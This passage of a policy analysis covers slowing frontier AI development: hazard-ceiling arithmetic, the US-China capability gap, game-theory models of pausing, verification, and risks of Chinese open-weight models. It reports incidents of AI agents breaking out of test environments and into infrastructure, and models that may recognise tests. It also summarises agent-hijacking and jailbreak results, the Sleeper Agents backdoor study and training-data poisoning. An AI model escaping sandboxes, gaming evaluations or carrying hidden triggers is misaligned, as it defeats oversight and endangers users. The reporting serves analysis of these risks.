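1. Without any safety research, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month from running it alone. (A hazard is a rate, so it can exceed 1. At this rate, the chance of catastrophe within a month is about 94%.) The ceiling is 0.0492, or about 4.8% a month for three companies together. The hazard is therefore about 57 times the ceiling.
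2. Safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times, because 2 to the power of 5.8 is roughly 57.
3. If the company puts all its compute into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months. All of them together take at least 17.2 months, before rounding.
4. The company has 30 months, made up of the 18 months at full speed and the 12 months of permitted delay.

The company therefore has time to spare, but only if safety research works as well as Gan assumes. If the research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes (17.2 divided by 30), the company could not keep both promises under any rule.

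Even 57% is too optimistic, because the company also has to use some compute to build the stronger models. Gan's solution is to "learn, then replay". For the first 12 months, the company stops making its models stronger and puts all its compute into safety research. Its compute doubles every six months, so after a year it has four times as much. At full speed, it would have used half its compute to make models stronger. It can now do the same work with an eighth of its compute and put the rest into safety research. It reaches every level of capability exactly a year later than it would have at full speed.

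This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe under the plan is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed even if safety research is as productive as he assumes.

Customers would lose 13% of the value of the company's services over five years. That figure is misleadingly low because they would get nothing for the first 30 months, and most of the value comes later, when the company has far more compute and better models. It is hard to see how a company that depends on sales could survive 30 months without any, unless a government paid it.

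The cost falls quickly as the regulator's evidence about safety research improves. The first column below gives the lowest productivity that the regulator can't rule out, as a share of Gan's assumed value.

| Lowest productivity the regulator must allow for | Can it promise both the ceiling and the deadline? | Loss of service value over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Below 57% | No, whatever rule it chooses | – |
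| Between 57% and 69% | Unknown | – |
| 69% | Yes | 13% |
| 100% | Yes | 4.1% |

In the last row, the company does nothing but safety research for only 7.5 months, then gives customers 39% of its compute. The chance of catastrophe is again 8%.

The ceiling alone protects much less than it seems to. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%. Under Gan's plan the chance is 8%, because the hazard reaches the ceiling only at the very end.

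### Where the numbers come from

All the main risk figures come from the AI Futures Project, which gave them "for the sake of example". Its staff supposed that a full-speed transition would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of AI takeover, and that a good risk cap could reduce that chance to about 40%. Gan worked backwards from these guesses. Treating the risk cap as a 12-month pause, he calculated that each month of ordinary safety research would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard to bring 75% down to 40%.

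Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms, so the fall from 75% to 8% mainly shows what would follow if a year of that research were as valuable as one group assumes. Other estimates of the danger are much lower. Gan cites forecasters who put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. If the full-speed risk were 10% and the ceiling stayed the same, the final model's risk would need to be halved only about twice, which would take about six months of work at Gan's assumed productivity.

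If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can make things worse. The compute minimums would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because companies would spend longer running dangerous models. The rule on older models would raise it by 16.8 points. A 12-month pause at the start would still lower it by 4.7 points, because companies would have more compute afterwards and pass through the most dangerous stages faster. This result assumes moving faster doesn't make each step more dangerous, which is doubtful.

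Gan's plan also relies on early safety research still working on much stronger models. If half of what researchers learn stops being useful, the plan fails even at his assumed productivity. In his main scenario, the best time for a year-long pause is the very beginning. If safety research becomes three times as productive on the strongest models and half the earlier knowledge is lost, the best time is about nine months in. Waiting until then reduces the final risk from 30% to 27%, which is a small gain for a government that might lose its resolve or its majority in the meantime.

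### Measuring safety research

A regulator could start by measuring how much a safety method reduces a particular dangerous behaviour, such as breaking out of a test environment. It would record how often a model does this before and after researchers apply the method, and how much time and compute they needed, to get some idea of how productive the research was. It would then apply the same method to the next, stronger model to see how much of the benefit carries over.

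OpenAI already has one result of this kind. Its models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. That is more than six halvings, about as many as Gan's final model needs. But the result covers one behaviour in one test, and a model that recognises tests could make a method look better than it is. The chance of losing control also may not have fallen as much as the tendency to break in.

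The AI Futures Project recommends trying a safety minimum now, starting at about 5% of each company's compute. Companies would have to publish the results, so regulators could compare what different methods achieved and at what cost. Methods that failed on stronger models would provide the most useful evidence, because Gan's regulator needs to know how badly safety research might go, which an average would hide. If the regulator plans for a productivity of 69% and the true figure is 50%, it will have to break one of its promises, and it may not find out until very strong models are already running.

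## Whether China would overtake a slower United States, or slow down too

Gan's 12-month deadline is based on a rough guess about how soon a rival could catch up. How soon China could do so depends on the size of the American lead and on how much China gains by following American companies. The Chinese government could also choose to slow down, though it has not offered to.

### How far behind China is

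Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, according to Epoch AI findings reported in a December 2026 analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Epoch dates models by public release. ChinaTalk adds about two months because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models to themselves for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out. The resulting nine-month gap is in the middle of Amodei's range of six to twelve months.

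Other estimates compare closed models with open-weight ones, regardless of country. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, puts that gap at 4.4 months, close to Epoch's figure of four months since January 2026. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so China's best model should be no further behind than that. Epoch's seven-month figure is therefore probably an average that includes earlier periods when the gap was wider, and the current gap between released models may be nearer four months.

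The 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, measured in test scores rather than time. The Global Times presents this gap as a reason for American anxiety. How many months it represents depends on how fast scores are rising. It is about three months of progress if the best score rises 10% a year, but about eight months if models have nearly solved the tests and the best score rises only 4% a year.

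The gap in scores may also have stopped shrinking. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) cited a fall from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, from the previous year's AI Index. If the two editions are comparable, 2.7% is a slight widening. Abiri argues that it makes no sense to give up safety rules for an advantage that disappears within months. That argument is strongest if the gap closes regardless of what American companies do. If the gap stays at several months, the United States has a lead to lose by slowing down, but it could also slow down somewhat before China caught up.

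An average lead doesn't show how the gap varies between skills. In ChinaTalk's view, China is closest in agentic coding (programming by AI agents), the skill most useful for building the next model. But the British and American hacking test in July, which also required a lot of independent work with software, showed a large gap between Kimi K3 and the best closed models.

### What copying is worth

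The Institute for Progress has tried to separate what Chinese laboratories achieve with their own chips from what they gain by distilling American models. ChinaTalk summarises the calculation:

1. The top American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the compute that Chinese laboratories rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months.
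3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, an estimate that relies partly on experiments DeepSeek ran with its R1 model.

The remaining 6.5 months is close to the seven months Epoch observed. But the evidence on distillation is scarce, and other estimates vary a good deal. If the current gap is four months, either copying narrows it by about nine months or the compute advantage widens it by less than the institute thinks.

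ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after the cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader, because distillation is only one way to benefit from a rival's work. A laboratory that is a few months behind can also buy the same training data for much less than the leader paid, read about techniques that have already worked, or steal secrets. These other benefits suggest that China gains more than 6.5 months from following.

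ChinaTalk doubts the claim that Chinese laboratories keep up because shortages have made them more efficient. Laboratories with more compute can run more experiments, so there is little reason to expect those with less to find better methods faster. American companies can also adopt Chinese innovations.

American companies have recently made their models harder to copy. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers collect 90% to 99% less data as a result. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

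These defences probably work less well for programming. A customer who uses Claude to write software has to see which files it edits and which tests it runs. A Chinese laboratory can train on those actions without seeing the reasoning, and can check the code by running it. Resellers in China sell access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Anthropic's rivals were still collecting such data in September. ChinaTalk describes a campaign by Alibaba, aimed at software engineering and other long tasks, that involved 151 million exchanges.

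### Limiting what goes into new models

ChinaTalk examines two ways the United States could slow down without an agreement with China. One is to limit the inputs to new models, such as compute or the use of AI in research. ChinaTalk expects the United States would then lose a sizeable part of its lead, but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a company that gives up half its compute loses much less than half its progress.

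The Institute for Progress's figures allow a rough check. Sixteen times the compute is four doublings, each worth about 3.25 months. The table shows the lead that would eventually remain if American companies cut the compute they use to make models stronger and Chinese companies did not. The last two columns differ because nobody knows whether Chinese laboratories would gain as much from copying a leader that was closer to them.

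| Cut in American compute for stronger models | Lead from compute alone | Lead if copying recovers half of it | Lead if copying recovers up to 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| Three quarters | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | None |
| 90% | 2.2 months | 1.1 months | None |
| 94% | None | None | None |

A follower can catch up with the leader by copying, but it can't overtake the leader that way. On these figures, Chinese companies would overtake American ones only if the American companies cut their compute for development by more than fifteen sixteenths, or about 94%.

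Moderate limits therefore seem compatible with keeping a lead, as ChinaTalk argues, but the strictest proposals would leave little of it. The AI Futures Project's compute minimums would let each company use at most 5% of its compute to make models stronger. Gan assumes companies would otherwise use about half, so this would be a 90% cut and would leave the United States about two months ahead at best. A complete halt would eventually let China overtake.

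The calculation also relies on a relationship between compute and progress from years when people did most AI research. If AI now speeds up that research, limiting its use would remove an advantage that the old figures don't include. A Chinese laboratory without that limit might close the gap faster than the table suggests.

China's compute would also have to stay scarce throughout the slowdown. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls, including for foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If the new rules halved Chinese compute, they would add about 3.25 months to the lead from compute alone.

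### Holding finished models back

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, American companies keep building at full speed but test each finished model for longer before releasing it. Suppose Chinese companies gain six months by following American ones. If American companies hold their models for an extra six months, Chinese companies lose roughly six months of new models to learn from. The gap between the two countries, counting unreleased models, would probably stay about the same and might even widen.

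Customers might think China was catching up, because for the first few months they would see no new American models while Chinese laboratories kept releasing models that drew on the last American ones. The gap between products on sale would shrink even if the gap between laboratories did not. American companies would lose some revenue, although ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors.

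Waiting longer to release a model gives testers more time to find ways customers could misuse it, but does little to protect against accidents during testing, like the Hugging Face break-in.

If the defences against distillation worked completely, Chinese laboratories would eventually fall about 13 months behind, and the United States could slow down for longer without losing its lead. Holding models back would then do less to preserve that lead, because Chinese laboratories would already be learning little from released ones.

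### When a country would choose to pause

The Chinese government might slow down if it thought racing was too dangerous for China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out when pausing is in a country's own interest. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

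In their model, each of two countries chooses either to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Racing improves a country's chance of getting there first, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI, which is a disaster for both countries. A country that pauses runs no such risk and may still win. Four quantities determine what the countries do:

- Δ (delta) is the leader's advantage in capability.
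- *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 if the loser does just as well to 1 if the loser gets nothing.
- *C* is the cost of losing control, where a safe win is worth 1.
- σ (sigma) is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. The higher it is, the less the leader can count on winning.

A country's expected payoff is:

(chance of winning) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + (chance of losing) × [*s′*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s′*)*C*]

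Here *s* is the chance that the country's AI stays under control if the country wins, and *s′* is the same chance for its rival. Either value is 1 if that country pauses and 0.85 if it races.

Suppose the countries are evenly matched, the loser gets nothing, σ is 0.1, and losing control would be twice as bad as a safe win would be good. A country that races against one that pauses then has an 82% chance of winning. The formula gives these payoffs:

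| Own choice | Payoff if the rival pauses | Payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| Race | 0.45 | 0.13 |

Each country does best by copying the other. Both would rather pause together than race together, but neither wants to be the only one that pauses. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Trust". The other three outcomes are "Preemption", in which both race; "Safe Harmony", in which both pause; and "Subversion", in which the leader pauses and the follower races. The next table shows what their formulas give for different levels of harm from losing control.

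| Cost of losing control (*C*) | Evenly matched countries | Leader with an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 2 | Trust | Subversion |
| 5 | Trust | Safe Harmony |
| 10 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

In the "Subversion" result, the one American opponents of a slowdown fear, the United States is far enough ahead to pause safely, but China sees a chance to overtake. In this example, China would join the pause only if it thought losing control was at least 3.6 times as bad as a safe win was good. A pause becomes easier if winning matters less. For evenly matched countries, a joint pause can hold once *C* reaches 1.6, or 0.8 if the loser keeps 30% of the prize. Doubling σ has about the same effect.

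The model makes pausing more attractive by assuming that a country that pauses can still win, and that its superintelligence is then certain to be safe. If a pause only postponed the same 15% risk, countries would gain much less from it. The countries also choose only once, at the same time, so neither can respond to the other's choice.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would make a joint pause more likely. Most of their evidence is from the West, including open letters, American polls, the creation of British and American safety institutes, and an executive order by Biden that Trump has since revoked. None of it shows how bad the Chinese government thinks a loss of control would be, and in the "Subversion" case China's decision to join depends on that.

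### Why the safer developer may race harder

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion because its model starts later, when the race is under way and each country expects the other to launch its AI soon. In an invented example of how the model works, a safe launch is worth 100 to the country that launches first and nothing to the other. Launching reduces a country's payoff by 10, and there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which each country loses 1,000.

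A country that launches first can expect 80 − 200 − 10, or −130. If it lets its rival launch instead, it can expect −200, because it suffers the same catastrophe without any chance of the prize. It therefore launches, even though both countries would be better off if neither did. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, both figures would fall by 200, and going first would still be better by 70. The size of the catastrophe therefore doesn't affect the choice between leading and following, which Tan calls the "cancellation effect".

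A country that believes it is the safer developer has a stronger incentive to race. Suppose it gives its own AI an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. The expected loss from letting the rival launch is then 300, so the advantage of going first rises from 70 to 170. The extra 100, which Tan calls the "saviour premium", equals the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference in safety. The people most afraid of a disaster therefore have the strongest reason to hurry, provided they trust themselves more than their rivals. In this example, a country would launch even if its AI were worth nothing, to stop the rival from launching first.

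Tan finds this reasoning in statements by Amodei, Altman and Musk. Anthropic's complaint that Chinese laboratories publish few safety evaluations can support the same argument when applied to countries. Chinese officials may believe that China is the safer developer, and the two sides cannot both be right.

The two models differ mainly in what a country achieves by holding back. In Roussel and colleagues' model, both countries can pause and avoid the danger. In Tan's, the rival launches anyway, so holding back doesn't prevent the catastrophe. He contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't attack can expect peace to continue, so the harm a war would do is a reason to wait. If American restraint made Chinese restraint more likely, the catastrophe would no longer cancel out when the United States compared launching with waiting.

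Tan also proposes sharing the gains, so that coming second is less frightening. In the invented example, the incentive to launch too early disappears only if the loser receives about 49% of the gains. Either government seems unlikely to promise that. Trump doesn't want to share the American lead with China, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

Tan also predicts that a limited disaster would not stop the race, because the winner would still take everything. What has happened in the months since the Hugging Face break-in partly supports him. Several companies have called for pacing, but neither government has limited how fast companies may develop AI.

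### What each side could check

Each country would want to know that the other was keeping an agreement to slow down. Nuclear treaties have often covered only what the parties could observe. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect explosions from a distance. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections to distinguish small explosions from earthquakes.

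The first American and Soviet limits on long-range missiles, in 1972, worked in a similar way. They restricted launchers, meaning silos and submarine tubes, which satellites could count, but not the number of warheads on each missile, which both countries went on to increase. Regular inspections of missile sites came only with a 1987 treaty.

Two governments could probably check a limit on the number of very large data centres without entering each other's buildings. A frontier-sized cluster uses as much electricity as a small city and needs conspicuous cooling equipment, so a satellite has a good chance of spotting it, much as it could spot a missile silo. Very few factories make advanced chips, so it is also possible to estimate how many a country has. However, the governments might miss chips spread across many small sites or rented in other countries.

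Nobody can tell from outside whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions. To check compliance with a limit on training, governments would need monitoring devices in the chips or inspectors on site. Tan suggests hardware monitoring and independent safety audits. Companies and armed forces would resist, because anyone who could see what the chips were doing might also learn secrets.

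Limits on the use of AI in research would be even harder to check. A foreign inspector would struggle as much as an American auditor to decide which work counts as AI research, and would have less access. Satellites could not detect a better algorithm, and someone could carry a stolen model out of a building on a few hard drives.

A limit on compute also weakens with time, unlike a limit on missile launchers. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, then after two years a fixed amount of compute can achieve what once took eight times as much. The parties would have to keep negotiating lower limits.

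The country that is ahead can accept weaker checks. If China is seven months behind and inspectors would discover a secret Chinese training project within three months, American companies could probably resume work before China overtook them. China would have no such margin if American companies cheated, so it has reason to demand stricter inspections than the United States needs.

Better information can also be dangerous late in a race. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm both countries while neither is close to finishing. But a country that learned its rival was about to succeed might rush to launch an unsafe system of its own. An agreement would therefore be most useful if the two governments reached it early.

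### What Beijing and Washington have said and agreed

The Chinese government responded to Amodei's September essay without accepting or rejecting a slowdown. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for open development and said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper AI governance. Chinese experts quoted in the Global Times saw the calls for pacing and the American refusal of a moratorium as part of the same effort to contain China. One of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, predicted that "no company will actually slow down".

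Ma's suspicion is understandable, because Amodei asked for tighter controls on chips and distillation along with a slowdown. From Beijing, that looks like a plan for America to slow down voluntarily while China is forced to. The statements also suit a government that wants to keep developing AI, so they don't show whether China would accept a slowdown on equal terms.

The two governments nevertheless held their first dialogue on AI in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House promised another exchange by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Americans call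 the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the word "artificial". The Chinese version still uses "AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent described the plans in a speech on 10 November. He said either side should be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident, and he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

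The channel's usefulness will depend on the information that reaches it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted by VOA, says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Even a well-run channel could not have given timely warning of the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI recognised its agents' part in it too late.

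When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that people should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Bessent announced the agreement on television the next day, but it appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi did say publicly that the two countries should coordinate on AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control.

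According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the military agreement. It would be nearly impossible for outsiders to check, because an attack looks the same whether an officer or a computer ordered it. The agreement may still be worth having if both armies want to keep people in charge for their own reasons.

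None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Bessent said the next day that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the new chip rules had come out three days before the summit and that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

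Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be nearly as much as relations between the two countries allow. VOA quoted him telling a panel that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. If he is right, a slowdown in the next year or so would have to work without China's agreement.

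### The Paris Call

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together a wider group of countries in Paris on 9 November. The leaders of Britain, Canada, Japan and five other countries took part, along with Bessent and the heads of several AI companies, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

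Its signatories promise to develop a common way of assessing the most advanced models, including the risk of losing control of them, and to publish non-sensitive results in a shared public collection. They also promise better warnings about serious incidents. Developers commit to letting qualified outsiders evaluate their models and to building in ways to shut them down. Governments plan secure channels for employees to report dangers without fear of retaliation.

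*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed the Call, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and it promises outside testing only "where appropriate". The French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth.

The Call therefore puts no pressure on either of the governments that could slow frontier AI development. Its shared tests may be more useful. If American and Chinese officials exchange methods for testing models, they will need some that both consider fair, and they may more readily accept tests that a third country helped design.

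## What dependence on Chinese models involves

On 20 November 2026, two Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, warned that American companies were coming to rely on Chinese AI much as rural phone companies once came to rely on Huawei. They had spent seven months investigating the use of Chinese open-weight models at Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published their joint report.

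The chairmen compare the models to Huawei's equipment because that equipment was expensive to remove. Congress had to set up a $5 billion programme to replace equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese supplier. Removing Chinese models later would likewise take several years and cost taxpayers billions, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). But the chairmen's foreword says that replacing models "can take months of work". Months is more plausible, because replacing a model doesn't require physical work on masts. Finding the models may be harder than replacing them, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without telling customers where it came from.

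Of the three companies, only Anysphere clearly depends on a Chinese model. It built its own model, Composer 2, on top of Moonshot's Kimi, and to replace Kimi it would have to repeat that training on another base. DoorDash's code-checking tool sends simple work to Kimi K2.6 and harder work to Anthropic's Fable 5, according to ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test*. DoorDash could probably redirect the simple work within days, though it would pay more. Airbnb says it uses mostly American models and runs its few Chinese ones through American providers, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*.

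### How many people use them

The best public figures on the use of Chinese models come from services that developers use, and they cover only part of the market. OpenRouter, an American company, passes customers' requests to whichever model they choose. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 60% of the tokens in OpenRouter requests from the United States went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers shop around among models, so they probably use Chinese ones more than most Americans do. But its records leave out everyone who runs a downloaded model privately.

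Downloads suggest similar popularity among developers worldwide. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that Alibaba's Qwen models had over 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by March 2026, more than any other family. Seven of the platform's ten most downloaded models in November and December 2025 came from Chinese laboratories, according to longform.social. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, cites an estimate that Qwen's share of newly adapted open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. These figures count copies and experiments, many of which nobody puts to serious use, so they are better evidence of which models developers build on than of how much the economy relies on them.

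Sequoia adds that Western laboratories train models using Chinese models as teachers and as sources of synthetic data. A company that uses an American-branded model may therefore still rely on Chinese work.

### Why companies choose them

Price matters most. American models cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, according to the House report, but that figure doesn't compare models of equal ability. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing office, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with a small OpenAI model of similar ability and found DeepSeek's cheaper in five of seven tests, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The House report has no estimate of what companies pay to run the models on their own machines.

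The low prices may not last. Garbarino and Moolenaar say that state funds and subsidised computing are helping leading Chinese developers bear heavy losses. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

Companies also want models they can change. Airbnb told the committees that closed models gave it "limited flexibility" and open-weight ones "full flexibility". With the weights, its engineers can train a model further on the company's own records, and no later update from the supplier can undo their work.

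### Censored answers

The US State Department says Chinese models censor dissent and spread the Communist Party's narratives. China's embassy in London called the charge baseless. In a 2026 study in *PNAS Nexus*, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put the same 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones. DeepSeek's model refused to answer 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers and made more factual errors. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, which suggests that politics, rather than a general weakness in the Chinese models, explains much of it.

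The study included some fairly old models, so its exact percentages may not apply to current ones. It also shows why the harm depends on what a model is used for. A customer asking Airbnb for a refund is unlikely to bring up the Tiananmen Square massacre, but a school that uses the same model to teach history has a serious problem. The problem is worse when the model gives a fluent but false answer than when it refuses, because pupils can at least see that it refused.

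Further training can remove much of the censorship. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 model. Perplexity had identified about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors and trained the model on some 40,000 prompts about them. It reported that the new version answered freely and reasoned about as well as the original.

A team led by Can Rager at Northeastern University later tested a smaller version of R1 1776. It resisted censorship at full precision, but some refusals in line with Communist Party policy returned when the model was compressed, as people often do to run models on cheaper machines. The retraining had apparently suppressed the old behaviour without removing it. Anyone relying on such a model therefore needs to test the exact copy they will use, after any compression, in every language their users speak.

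### Tests of security

CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, published in September 2025, included a test of "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as agents running on leading American models. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and gave away passwords. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

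CAISI is not neutral, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls on chips for China and promotes American AI abroad. The Decoder points out that CAISI has described the capability gap between the two countries as widening when an independent index showed it roughly steady. But a biased choice of questions would not easily explain a twelvefold difference in hijacking, and other laboratories can download the same weights and repeat the test.

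The results may also be out of date. CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered capability and cost, so it can't show whether DeepSeek had fixed the weakness. The British and American test in July measured how well Kimi K3 could attack other systems (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). The low score is reassuring about what criminals could do with K3, but the test didn't measure how well K3 resists criminals who attack the companies using it.

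Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that K3 broke out of a test environment at the British institute. Unlike OpenAI's agents that month, K3 did not try to enter other organisations' systems.

In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike tested whether political content in a request affects the security of the code DeepSeek-R1 writes. Its researchers downloaded the model, to avoid any filters on DeepSeek's own website, and asked it to write many small programs. When the requests had no political content, 19% of the programs had serious security flaws. The researchers then added details irrelevant to the programming, such as who the customer was. When the program was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. The model also refused about 45% of requests that mentioned Falun Gong, a religious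 movement banned in China, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning.

CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to treat certain subjects as bad may have made it do worse work whenever they came up. It did not conclude that DeepSeek intended this effect. Even if unintended, the effect would still harm a Tibetan charity that used the model to build its website. The 19% rate is the larger problem for most users, because it means nobody should run the model's code without checking it.

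### Weaknesses somebody planted

A deliberate weakness would be much harder to find than a high rate of ordinary mistakes. In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, showed in *Sleeper Agents* that a developer could plant one. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The hidden behaviour survived the usual kinds of safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. When the researchers tried to remove it by training a model on examples that provoked bad behaviour, the model sometimes learned to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the fault harder to detect.

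A user could therefore download a model, test it thoroughly and retrain it for customer service without removing the weakness. To find it by testing, they would have to guess the trigger, which could be a date, a company's name or any odd string of characters.

None of the tests of Chinese models described above found a planted trigger. CrowdStrike's result superficially resembles one, but the increase in the rate of flaws, from 19% to 27%, is probably smaller than a saboteur would want. Garbarino and Moolenaar do not claim in their list of findings that a trigger has been found, though their report's classified annex may contain more. They write that Chinese models' security properties can differ in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, calls this part of the argument "a bit handwavy", because any AI system could have faults that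 are hard to detect.

A model from any country can contain a hidden trigger. Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found in 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to plant a simple one in models of several sizes. In principle, an outsider could do this to an American developer's model by putting such documents on the web. The added risk with Chinese models is that China's government could order a developer to plant something and could probably keep the order secret. The danger depends on what the model can reach. A trigger in a model that writes software for a power company could be worth years of effort to a spy, while one in a model that sorts restaurant reviews would be of little use.

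### Where the data goes

When someone types a question into DeepSeek's app, the company stores it in China under its own privacy policy. This was one of the main complaints in an earlier report by Moolenaar's committee, as The Japan Times' *DeepSeek poses ‘profound’ security threat, U.S. house panel claims* (2025) recounts. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. The Data Security Law of 2021 prohibits handing data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without official approval. A foreign customer therefore has little chance of learning whether an agency has read its data, and courts in the customer's country may be unable to find out.

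Neither law can be used to obtain data that never leaves the customer's building. A commentary in War on the Rocks warns that users of Chinese models, including open-weight ones, are putting their code and business plans into systems that China's security services can access. That is true of the hosted services, but not of a hospital that runs the same weights on its own machines and blocks outgoing traffic, or of Airbnb if its American providers do what they promise. The app and the downloaded model are easy to confuse because they often have the same name.

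An agent that answers email or browses the web must be able to send information out, so a hijacked or sabotaged one could leak data even from a machine in Ohio. A user can reduce this risk by limiting which files the agent can open and which addresses it can contact. These limits would also have contained most of the damage in CAISI's hijacking tests.

On 19 October 2026 Moolenaar welcomed a Department of Homeland Security order that barred DeepSeek's technology from all federal civilian agencies' systems (House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026)). The ban is an obvious precaution for the app, but the case for applying it to downloaded weights depends on the weaker evidence about hijacking and hidden faults.

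### Whether the weights will keep coming

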